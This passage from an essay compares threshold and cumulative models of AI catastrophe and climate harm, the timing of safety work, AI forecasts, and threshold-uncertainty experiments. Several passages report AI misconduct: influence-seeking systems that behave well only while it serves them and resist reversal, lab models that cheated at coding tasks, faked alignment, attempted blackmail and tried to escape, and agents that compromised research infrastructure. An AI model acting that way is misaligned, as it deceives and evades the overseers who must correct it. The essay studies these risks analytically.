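Christiano's account contains a threshold too. Besides the slow decline, Christiano describes AI systems that seek influence and behave well as long as that serves them. At some point society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, and the influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to keep behaving well. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano adds that people who have delegated most work to something like 100 billion AI "employees" will eventually be unable to reverse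 the change, because the AIs doing the work won't want them to.

Kulveit and colleagues' account also implies a threshold, but for a different reason. They argue that people's losses of influence reinforce each other, as when companies use economic power to shape policy, which brings them still more economic power. Suppose that each point of influence people lose leads to the loss of another r points a few years later, and so on. If r is 0.5, an initial loss of one point grows to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or two points in total. For any r below 1, the total is 1/(1 − r), so it is 10 points if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. This could take a century without any dramatic event, but the outcome still depends on whether r is below 1.

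The value of preventive work then depends heavily on r. Lowering r from 0.5 to 0.49 saves 0.04 points for each point initially lost, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0.89 saves 0.9 points, about 23 times as much. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1.49 only delays total loss.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also notice what is happening to them and resist. In the formula, strong enough resistance makes r negative. If r is −0.5, an initial loss of one point shrinks to two-thirds of a point. Kulveit et al. partly anticipate this objection, arguing that companies and officials who resist will lose out to those who don't. This is plausible for a single company in a competitive market, but less so for a large country that can regulate all its companies.

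Resistance wouldn't necessarily make the path smooth, either. Jedlička expects AI futures to branch, reverse or jump, and suggests that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval before anyone builds it.

### A yes-or-no label on a continuous loss

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "catastrophe", which suggests something that either happens or doesn't. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares several definitions and concludes that the best is probably close to defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Greaves admits that "a large fraction" is vague; it could reasonably mean 90% or 50%.

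The loss from an AI catastrophe can be any fraction from nothing to everything, but only losses above some cut-off count as an "existential catastrophe". If the cut-off is 90%, reducing a loss from 91% to 89% prevents an existential catastrophe, while reducing a loss from 80% to 60% doesn't, although it saves ten times as much. Someone deciding what to work on should care about the size of the reduction, not whether it crosses the cut-off.

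Greaves gives the example of a worldwide dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. If humanity's potential means the best future it could still reach, the dictatorship has not reduced it, because that future is still possible. Greaves counts the takeover as an existential catastrophe anyway, because it makes a good future so much less likely. If we assume for simplicity that life under the dictatorship is worth nothing and that its overthrow would restore everything, a 1% chance of overthrow means a 99% loss of expected value, and a 40% chance means a 60% loss. Each additional percentage point in the chance of overthrow is worth the same amount, whether or not the total loss is large enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

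Greaves discusses a version of the definition of existential catastrophe that compares the expected value of the future at two times, using objective chances instead of anyone's beliefs. This version can apply to a slow decline. If the expected value falls by 3% a year, it halves in about 23 years and falls by 90% in about 76. An existential catastrophe then occurs over the 76 years, but not within any single year.

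A decisive moment can also pass without anyone noticing. Greaves imagines people who still hope to overthrow a dictatorship that AI has secretly made permanent. Intuitively, the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over, and people who later discover that it is permanent are learning about a catastrophe that has already happened. So even if Christiano is right that people may never agree on when things went wrong, there could still have been a decisive moment.

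The philosopher William MacAskill argued in 2025 that futures in which humanity survives may also differ enormously in value, and that improving them deserves much more attention than it gets. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and the average future in which it survives is worth 40% of the best achievable one. The expected value is then 36% of the best. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 40%, while making every future in which humanity survives as good as possible would raise it to 90%. These numbers are illustrative and don't show which goal is easier to advance.

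If MacAskill is right, one person could do some good without determining whether humanity survives. For example, a small improvement in the values that people build into long-lasting AI systems might persist for a very long time. But a decision about those values could also have a threshold, such as a majority vote. There may also be few futures of middling value. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky might say that a superintelligence whose goals are nearly right would still kill everyone. In that case, almost all the probability would lie on very good futures and on extinction, and the single-event view would be a good approximation.

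### All-or-nothing outcomes without an all-or-nothing response

Whether the outcome is all or nothing is a separate question from whether safety work affects it through a threshold, though people often treat the two as the same. Safety work can affect either an all-or-nothing outcome or a range of losses, and in both cases the effect can be gradual or depend on a threshold.

| | Work has no effect until the total reaches a threshold | Each unit of work helps a little |
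|---|---|---|
| **All-or-nothing outcome** | A method for controlling superintelligence that is useless until it is complete | Inspections that each lower the chance of a fatal accident |
| **Graded outcome** | A law that keeps some decisions in human hands, if enough legislators support it | Many local decisions that each keep a little human control |

Suppose a machine has 1,000 parts, and exactly one has a hidden fault that will kill everyone when the machine starts. Each inspector checks a different part, chosen at random, and repairs the fault if it is there. Either everyone dies or nobody does, but each inspection lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, however many other inspectors there are. The inspections don't have to reach a minimum number before they help, so nobody has to estimate how far away a threshold is.

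Suppose instead that every part has a fatal fault. The first 999 repairs achieve nothing, and the last one saves everyone. The outcome is the same as before, but there is a single threshold at 1,000 repairs. If ten parts have faults, the result is in between. Checking half the parts gives only about a 0.1% chance of catching all ten, and checking 90% gives about a 35% chance, so the last 100 inspections provide nearly two-thirds of the total benefit. The more things that must all go right, the more the effect of effort resembles a threshold.

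Safety work could also lower the yearly chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years is about 39%. Each cut of 0.01 percentage points in the yearly chance lowers the 50-year chance by about 0.3 points, and the tenth cut lowers it by about as much as the first. This resembles Kagan's exception, in which each act carries its own fixed chance of causing the disaster.

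Yudkowsky's argument about having only one try is therefore compatible with safety work gradually improving the odds. In 1993 NASA lost its Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit, and the mission had no second chance. But Yudkowsky grants that the probe might have failed even earlier if its engineers had had less experience. He does deny that anything like present methods could make superintelligence safe. In effect, he puts the chance of success close to zero and expects more technical work of the present kind to barely raise it. So he and Soares call for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI.

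People debated this distinction on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do as much good as possible. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda had posted there about how to explain existential risk to newcomers. One commenter objected that climate change can be mitigated, so everyone who works on it makes a little difference, whereas extinction is all or nothing. On this view, a person working to prevent extinction makes a difference only if their hours or money push the total past the level needed for survival.

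Others answered that elections are also all or nothing and that meat companies change production in large steps, yet voting and buying less chicken can still be worthwhile. These comparisons show that one person's expected effect isn't negligible just because the outcome is all or nothing, but they don't show that the effect is as large for extinction, where there are no polls to show how close the result is and, unlike in the meat trade, there may be only one threshold.

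The original commenter also argued that lowering the risk has little value if humanity goes extinct anyway. That is true in hindsight, just as a seat belt did no good in a crash that killed the driver. But people have to decide whether to lower the risk before they know the outcome, as they do when deciding whether to wear a seat belt.

The reply to this was stronger than the comparisons with elections and meat. It was based on Ord's estimate that humanity has about a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Cutting that risk to 1 in 60 would give humanity much more time to lower it further. The chance of surviving ten centuries would be about 16% if the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, and about 85% if it stayed at 1 in 60. Many separate improvements could contribute to such a reduction, though the reply didn't show that each one would.

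The same reasoning applies to people who add to the danger. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out that even a decisive catastrophe can have a cumulative cause, because each decision to release a slightly more advanced AI system adds a little to the total probability of extinction. If 1,000 releases each carry an independent 0.01% chance of catastrophe, the total chance is about 9.5%. Under a rule that calls for caution only when a risk is large enough, each release could be acceptable when judged individually, but all 1,000 unacceptable when judged together. Vredenburgh argues that the precautionary principle has this problem because it doesn't specify how many decisions to consider at once. Expected value reasoning avoids the problem by counting each 0.01% chance in full.

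### What the harms so far can show

By late 2026, people had documented many harmful or alarming acts by AI systems, but none had taken away humanity's ability to correct its mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases from before September 2025. Chatbots had reinforced users' delusions, and some of those cases ended in suicide. In laboratory tests, models had cheated at programming tasks, pretended to share their developers' goals, attempted blackmail and tried to escape from the computers they ran on.

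This record shows that developers can't reliably make AI behave as they intend, which every view described above assumes. It also shows that AI can do serious harm without ending the world, so not *all* AI harm is all or nothing. But it can't show what the largest harms would look like, because we should expect a period of small harms first whether the accumulative hypothesis is right or harm stays low until AI can overpower humanity and then jumps.

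The absence of medium-sized disasters is also hard to interpret. Christiano warns that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may get no medium-sized warnings at all. Vredenburgh describes how banks made the financial system more fragile by running down their cash reserves for decades before the 2008 crisis. As long as a bank in trouble could borrow from others, its problems didn't spread, so the system looked stable and regulators had little reason to become stricter.

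If a disruption in one area, such as a wave of AI-generated fraud, regularly made other areas less able to cope with their own shocks, that would support Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. Independent recovery in each area would count against it. Vredenburgh suggests developing tests of society's vulnerability to AI, similar to the stress tests that central banks have used since 2008 to estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock.

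For gradual disempowerment, whether people can take back decisions they have handed over to AI would be better evidence than the share of income that goes to workers, which could fall without people losing control. If governments and companies could still take back these decisions when they wanted to, even if it was difficult, the losses would be reversible so far, as Jedlička would expect. If doing so became steadily harder and attempts then began to fail, Kulveit and colleagues' account would look much stronger.

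The argument about a single try depends most on whether safety methods keep working as AI improves. Developers could test this by predicting how well a method will work on the next, more capable model. A long run of accurate predictions would suggest that lessons carry over well. If methods instead worked until a model had a realistic chance to resist and then suddenly failed, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares. Faster progress would leave time for fewer of these tests. In a reply about the book, MacAskill guesses that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring as much progress as three to five years do now. No test can cover the last step, because nobody can safely find out whether an AI able to overpower humanity would do so.

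## Harm that accumulates and harm with a deadline

If one AI system could permanently end human control, safety methods have to be ready before anyone builds it. Most climate work has no such deadline, because it reduces a harm that accumulates over time.

### Why late emission cuts still count

Carbon dioxide in the air is a *stock*, meaning that each year's emissions add to what is already there. The gas stays in the air for centuries (Dietz and Matei 2013). Warming is nearly proportional to the total emitted so far, so avoiding a tonne ten years from now lowers long-run warming by about as much as avoiding one today.

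Acting today is still slightly better, because it also prevents the warming during those ten years. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that the warming from one tonne costs $1.35 a year for 200 years. Avoiding a tonne now saves $270. Avoiding a tonne ten years from now saves $256.50 by the same date, only 5% less.

Missing a temperature target hardly changes this calculation. Chatham House's *Global warming* points out that temperatures begin to stabilise when emissions stop, and people can still stop emitting at 2 °C if they miss 1.5 °C. A tonne emitted just after warming passes 1.5 °C adds as much warming as one emitted just before.

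Many people nevertheless think of climate change as having a deadline. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the claim that the world had "12 years" left. Governments had agreed to prevent "dangerous" climate change, and later expressed this aim as a temperature limit. Scientists converted the limit into a *carbon budget*, the total carbon dioxide that people can emit without exceeding it, and then calculated how long present emissions would take to use up the budget. In 2018 the IPCC estimated that warming would probably reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the same rate. Headlines presented 2030, the earliest of those dates, as the last chance to avoid catastrophe.

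Asayama and colleagues argue that a deadline can tempt governments to extend it instead of meeting it. Governments can let warming exceed the limit temporarily and promise to remove the extra carbon dioxide later. They could also reflect sunlight away from the Earth, which would cool it quickly but leave the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, so they would have to keep doing it until somebody removed the gas. Talk of an emergency might also help justify authoritarian government.

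A deadline can also pass. In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in *Nature* that the Paris temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions kept rising or stayed level after 2020. At the end of those three years, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked what people should do now. On the stock view, the answer is much the same as before, since each further tonne still adds to the warming.

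Tipping points do set deadlines for preventing particular losses. Once warming has been high enough for long enough to make the loss of the Greenland ice sheet inevitable, avoiding another tonne of CO₂ can't save it. At 40 billion tonnes a year, warming rises by 0.1 °C about every five and a half years, so we would reach a threshold 0.1 °C away in about that time. *Overconfidence in overshoot* (Rogelj, 2023) warns that people underestimate the dangers of exceeding the Paris limits even temporarily. But there are many such thresholds at different and uncertain temperatures, so cuts made after one deadline has passed can still help to meet the others.

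Cutting emissions both reduces the stock and postpones these deadlines. Halving emissions would double the time left before a given threshold, to about eleven years. In AI, reducing the danger and postponing the deadline are usually separate activities. Progress on a safety method doesn't slow down the companies building more capable systems.

### Safety work that has to be ready in time

Suppose that a safety method helps only if researchers finish it, and developers adopt it, before somebody builds the first dangerous system. Let r be the person-years of safety work done each year, D the person-years still required, and t the number of years until the dangerous system. The method is ready in time if

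**r × t ≥ D.**

The final total is r × t, so anyone who doesn't know the deadline doesn't know the total, even if they know exactly how many people will be working.

If 2,000 people work on safety and the method requires another 20,000 person-years, they will need ten years. One more person who works for four of those years adds 4 person-years, so the field finishes about 17.5 hours sooner. That helps only if the dangerous system would have arrived during those 17.5 hours. If the system has a 5% chance of arriving in the year around the finishing date, spread evenly over the year, the four years of work have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being decisive.

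A contribution can also postpone the deadline. If a law or an agreement between companies delays the dangerous system by one month, all 2,000 people get another month to work, which adds about 167 person-years. That is about 42 times one person's four years, so with the same 5%, the delay has about a 1 in 240 chance of being decisive. Someone who spent four years working for a delay would do as well as the safety researcher if they had a 2.4% chance of achieving that one-month delay.

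This comparison assumes that the extra month's work is as useful as the rest. It may be more useful, because by then researchers know more about the system, or less useful, if the delay keeps them from studying the most capable models.

A pause in training may also delay the arrival of a dangerous system by less time than the pause lasts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, after the discovery that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For 2,000 people, that pause would add about 77 person-years only if it delayed a dangerous system by the full two weeks. In August OpenAI placed new security restrictions on a model called Astra. The computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers moved work to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline.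 Other companies may also continue during one company's pause, or catch up and then race harder.

On the other hand, the effort rate r may grow, and a delay adds time at the end, when the field would be largest. If the field grows by 20% a year from 2,000 people, it will have about 12,400 after ten years, and a month's delay will then be worth about 1,030 person-years. Automating research with AI could raise r much further, but it would also bring the deadline closer. OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher could do safety research, but warns that safety may not keep pace with capabilities.

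### What to do early and what to leave until later

The model counts every person-year equally, no matter when it is worked. Ord argued in a 2014 essay that the timing of work against existential risk can change the work's value by a factor of ten in either direction.

One reason to wait is that people see distant threats less clearly, which Ord calls *nearsightedness*. Someone who spends ten years on a safety problem may later discover that it was the wrong problem, or that other researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought that specific research in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

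Other kinds of work are better done early. Changing a field's direction helps more before many people have gone the wrong way. Early training is useful for longer, and an hour spent recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of later work, although recruiting too fast can damage a movement. Ord therefore recommended spending the following decade mainly on such preparation and more of the later decades on specific risks. This advice relied on a survey in which experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. If the dangerous system comes much sooner, there may be no time left to use the people and skills that the early work produced.

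Ord also considered work done in stages, each of which must be finished before the next begins. If a method needs six successive year-long experiments, nobody can have it ready in five years, however many people they hire. For such work, r × t is the wrong measure, because a delay helps and extra researchers may not. The comparison of 4 person-years with 167 therefore understates the advantage of delay.

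In a postscript, Ord accepted Cotton-Barratt's argument that a unit of specific research counts for more if the dangerous system comes soon. The table shows the size of this effect for a field of 2,000 people when nobody knows how much work is required, with D assumed to be log-uniform between 1,000 and 1,000,000 person-years.

| Years until the dangerous system | Chance that the field is ready | Chance that 4 extra person-years are decisive | Chance that one month's delay is decisive |
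|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 90 |
| 5 | 33% | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 420 |
| 10 | 43% | 1 in 35,000 | 1 in 830 |
| 25 | 57% | 1 in 86,000 | 1 in 2,100 |

Four person-years are five times as likely to be decisive with a one-year deadline as with a five-year one. But a person who starts today can do only one year's work before the one-year deadline, and that work has about a 1 in 14,000 chance of being decisive. This is only slightly better than the chance from four years' work with the five-year deadline.

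The advantage of the early case also depends on uncertainty about D. Someone who is sure the method requires about 20,000 person-years will think that neither a little extra work nor a month's delay can help if the system arrives next year. The field would be nine years short, so only a very long delay would help.

Cotton-Barratt thought people would probably neglect the early case because preparing for it is likely to look like a waste of time in hindsight. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, the preparation will look wasted 99 times out of 100, even if it was sensible. A field that seems too confident about an early date may also lose credibility when the date passes, as Asayama and colleagues fear for climate science. Cotton-Barratt proposed separate efforts for early and late arrival. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a later study from the Center on Long-Term Risk,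 argues that funders should probably be spending more now.

### How uncertain the AI deadline is

No forecast directly gives the date of the first dangerous system. Forecasters usually ask when AI will reach some level of ability, and an AI could become dangerous before or after that.

The fastest trends come from software tasks. The evaluation organisation METR measures an AI's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this horizon doubled every four months in METR's original chart, and that a November 2026 update found some abilities still improving exponentially. That update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities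 that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data. Changing how the analysis treats uncertainty about human completion times moved the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

It is less clear what these tasks imply about research as a whole. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with records of real work at AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as the one Google observed.

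Yet AI seems to be speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this estimate as a reason to move their forecasts earlier. They all now expect that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027 unless people deliberately slow it down. OpenAI, which says it already has an automated "research intern", aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though a company's aim is weak evidence about the date.

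Broader surveys give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that such disagreement among well-informed people is a reason to spread one's credence over a wide range of dates. He does this for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong.

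| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Aim of March 2028 |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI able to take over if misaligned | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals at non-physical work | If this century: 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
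| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | If this century: median 2047 |

The panel's dates are probably too late. Its median expert expected the best time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but a new Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. Still, the panel's forecasts for other professions may not be off by the same amount as its forecast for software tasks, and Naam's figures suggest that the difference could be large.

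These dates greatly affect what a contribution is worth. Taken at face value, the panel's figures imply about a 1.8% chance for each year from 2039 to 2050. If safety researchers would finish their work in that period, a month's delay would have about a 1 in 660 chance of being decisive, and 4 extra person-years about a 1 in 27,000 chance. Someone who gives 2027 a 60% chance, spread evenly over its months, and expects researchers to finish during that year would give a month's delay a 5% chance of being decisive. If the same person expected researchers to need until 2037, they would see little value in one month and much more in a pause of several years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until safety and security are much better.

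A wide range of possible dates also means that slow projects can still be worthwhile. Ord considers writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if it were sure to have its effect in time. For someone who puts that chance at 80%, the book would keep only 20%.

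### An experiment with an unknown last round

In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) tested whether people prepare earlier when they don't know the deadline. They had 246 people play a game in 41 groups of six. Each player started with 40 units of money and could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund in each round. If the fund reached 120 units before the game ended, the players kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they had a 90% chance of losing it all. An equal share of the target was 20 units per player.

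Some groups knew that the game would last ten rounds. For others, the game had a one-third chance of ending after each round from the eighth onwards. In the most uncertain version, it had a one-fifth chance of ending after each round from the sixth onwards. Every version lasted ten rounds on average, but in the two uncertain versions, a group that planned to reach the target in exactly ten rounds would more likely than not run out of time.

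| Last round | Groups that reached the target | Average round in which they reached it | Players in those groups who gave exactly the equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be the tenth | 8 of 12 | About 10 | 44% |
| Eighth or later | 9 of 14 | About 8 | 31% |
| Sixth or later | 7 of 15 | About 8 | 19% |

Players facing an uncertain deadline gave earlier and less equally than players who knew the deadline. In the successful groups, they also tended to give more after others had given more, a pattern not seen among players who knew the deadline. The share of successful groups was lowest in the most uncertain version, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

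The players had several advantages over people who work on AI safety. They knew the exact target and the odds that each round would be the last, and a unit given in the first round counted as much as one given in the eighth. But they couldn't postpone the end of the game. The experiment is some evidence that an uncertain deadline doesn't make people wait, but it can't show whether they would prepare enough when the target is also unknown.

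### When late safety work still helps

Safety knowledge accumulates, so work that misses a deadline can still be useful, though the deadline model counts it as worthless. A way to detect deception in one AI model may help with its successors, and a good inspection law can stay in force for decades. If AI risk recurs with each new system, work that comes too late for one may still be in time for the next, provided that people survive the first and can still correct their mistakes.

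Suppose that companies will release 20 powerful systems, each with the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a lasting safety method would halve this chance for every system that uses it.

| Chance of catastrophe per system | Total chance without the method | Total chance if the method is ready at the start | Total chance if it is ready after ten systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 10% | 14% |
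| 20% | 99% | 88% | 96% |

If each system has a 1% chance of being fatal, a method that arrives ten systems late provides about half of its benefit. At 20%, it provides less than a quarter, because people have only about an 11% chance of surviving long enough to use it. If the first system were certain to be fatal without the method, a late method would provide no benefit, as in the deadline model. So how strict the deadline is depends mostly on how dangerous the first systems are.

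High recurring risk also reduces the value of a safeguard that works only once. If it makes one of the 20 systems safe, people still have to survive the other 19. Their chance of doing so is about 83% if each system carries a 1% risk, but only about 1.4% if each carries 20%. Thorstad (2022) argues for a similar reason in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. The argument applies much less to work with lasting benefits, since a method that permanently lowered the risk from 20% to 1% per system would also protect people from the later systems.

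## How people behave when a threshold's location is uncertain

In the game with an unknown last round, players knew how much money they had to raise. Other experimenters have fixed the deadline and made the target uncertain. Their results matter to a contributor because the threshold density f depends partly on what other people will do, and people may give less when they don't know where the threshold is.

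### Five chips either way, or ten

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) had 500 German students play a game in groups of ten. Each student had €31 and could spend €11 of it on 20 poker chips for a common fund, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip in the fund paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the fund fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15.

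The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version. Some groups knew that it was exactly 150, while others knew only a range in which every value was equally likely. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

| What players knew about the threshold | Average group total | Lowest and highest totals | Players who gave at least what they had pledged | Groups (of 10) that avoided the catastrophe |
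|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 151 | 136–159 | 98% | 8 |
| 145 to 155 | 154 | 148–160 | 80% | 4 for certain; the other 6 had a 30% to 80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | 117 | 80–139 | 55% | 0 |
| 135 to 165 | 113 | 68–130 | 46% | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | 77 | 55–107 | 18% | 0 for certain; 1 had a 7% chance |

Groups did not do much worse when the threshold was uncertain by five chips either way, but every group failed when it was uncertain by ten chips either way. The students still judged the threshold well, and their guesses averaged about 150 chips whatever the range.

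### What a chip is worth to its buyer and to the group

The threshold density explains why the collapse comes where it does. If the range is W chips wide and the group's total lies inside it, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/W, so f is 1/W. The loss L is €15 for each player. An extra chip therefore returns to its buyer

**€0.05 + €15/W.**

An expensive chip costs €1, so it pays for itself only if the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips, which Barrett and Dannenberg call the dividing line. In a wider range, a self-interested player loses money on every expensive chip, whatever the others do. The ten players have only 100 cheap chips between them, too few to lift the total above the bottom of even the widest range. A player who expects the total to stay at or below that point would lose money on cheap chips too, because each costs €0.10 and returns €0.05.

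On the other side of the line, a player who expects the others to give their share does best by giving one too. Barrett had described this possibility for climate treaties, writing that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". But players still have to trust each other, because nobody can reach 145 chips alone, and a player who expects the others to give nothing does best by giving nothing.

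Uncertainty about the size of the loss should not have the same effect, because it leaves f unchanged and a player can use the average loss for L. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), an earlier experiment by the same two economists, found that cooperation survived when players were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be, but not when they were unsure where the threshold was.

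The analysis so far counts only a chip's benefit to the person who buys it. Each of the other nine players benefits by the same amount, so someone who cares equally about everyone should multiply the chip's return by ten.

| Width of the range | Return to the buyer of a €1 chip | Return to all ten players | Chance of ending inside the range that would justify the chip for an impartial player |
|---|---|---|---|
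| 10 | €1.55 | €15.50 | 3% |
| 20 | €0.80 | €8.00 | 7% |
| 30 | €0.55 | €5.50 | 10% |
| 100 | €0.20 | €2.00 | 33% |

Even with the widest threshold range, a €1 chip was worth €2 to the group. If all ten players in that version had bought every chip they could, each would have gone home with €30, but they averaged about €19 at most. By the rule Barrett and Dannenberg derive, eliminating the risk completely would have been best for the group even if it had taken 400 chips, twice as many as the players could buy.

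The last column is needed because these returns apply only when the total ends up inside the range. Below the range, an extra chip doesn't change the risk and is worth only €0.50 to the ten players together, half the price of an expensive chip. Every group in the 140–160 and 135–165 versions ended below the range. An impartial student who foresaw the others' choices would have bought all ten cheap chips and, in nearly every case, no expensive ones.

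The students couldn't foresee this. In the 140–160 version, a 7% chance of ending inside the range was enough to justify an expensive chip, and with pledges of about 151 chips per group, that must have seemed easy to meet. In the 100–200 version, the chance had to be one in three. Pledges came to about 158 chips per group, but only one group in ten reached the range.

Self-interest doesn't fully explain what the students did, since purely self-interested students would have contributed nothing in the three widest ranges. When students in the 100–200 version gave the main reason for their contributions, 24% mentioned their own payoff, 30% mentioned resignation or distrust, and 33% said they had put in cheap chips as a compromise between their own interest and the group's. They answered after seeing how the game had gone, so some may have been making excuses. Still, nobody in the version with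 a known threshold mentioned resignation.

### When uncertainty should increase contributions

A wider range of possible thresholds doesn't always weaken the incentive to contribute. In *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games* (McBride, 2010), each player in a group of five chose whether to contribute. If the players know that the threshold is three contributions, a player's contribution is decisive only when exactly two others contribute. If the threshold is equally likely to be any number from one to five, each contribution has a 1 in 5 chance of being decisive, however many others contribute.

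If reaching the threshold is worth more to each player than five times the cost of contributing, all five should contribute with the wide range, even if they are selfish. A known threshold of three gives only three of them a reason to contribute. If reaching the threshold is worth less than five times the cost, nobody should contribute with the wide range. McBride proves more generally that uncertainty raises contributions when the benefit is large enough and lowers them when it is small.

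The experiment only moderately supported these predictions. In an earlier version of the study, McBride (2003) reports that players gave more when they thought their contribution was more likely to be decisive, but not in a way that maximised their expected payoffs.

Older experiments resemble Kagan's fishing village more closely. Each player could claim any amount from a shared resource of unknown size, but everyone got nothing if the total claimed exceeded it. According to Barrett and Dannenberg's review, players tended to overestimate the resource when its size was more uncertain, and so claimed more. This mistake about where the threshold lies could ruin a fishing village even if everyone in it were unselfish.

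### Thresholds with unknown odds

In all these games, players knew how likely each possible threshold was. Economists call a threshold *ambiguous* when people don't know these probabilities. Experiments with ambiguous thresholds reproduce the problem that leads some philosophers to imprecise credences.

Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, compared known, risky and ambiguous thresholds. They put 180 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, each student could give €0, €2 or €4 to a common account. If the account didn't reach the threshold by the end, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money.

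Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. For others, it was equally likely to be any of 13 values from €0 to €240. In the ambiguous version, a student who didn't know the purpose of the task had distributed 52 balls among the same 13 values however they liked. A participant drew one at the end to set the threshold. Neither the players nor the experimenters knew the distribution during the game.

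| Threshold | Average group total | Lowest and highest totals | Groups that gave at least €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | €121 | €120–126 | 10 of 10 |
| Known odds | €101 | €58–122 | 2 of 10 |
| Unknown odds | €83 | €26–118 | 0 of 10 |

The fall from €121 to €101 is not a failure of cooperation, because €100 is the total that maximises the group's expected payout when the odds are known. A group that gives more has less money left to protect. A total of €80 would have been almost as good, with an expected group payout of about €71 instead of €72. The expensive failures were the groups that gave very little.

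It is also unclear how much of the further drop to €83 was due to ambiguity. Dannenberg and colleagues had only ten groups in each version, and the difference between known and unknown odds was not statistically significant once they controlled for the first proposals and first-round contributions.

In a much larger experiment, ambiguity made no difference to contributions on average. *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (2022) tested 1,500 people representative of the Spanish population in a game where success depended on the group's total contribution. Its model, which assumes that people facing ambiguity judge each choice by its worst case, predicts that they will give more than people who know the odds. Among the players' personal characteristics, ambiguity interacted mainly with attitude to risk, and that interaction increased contributions.

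### Warnings halfway through

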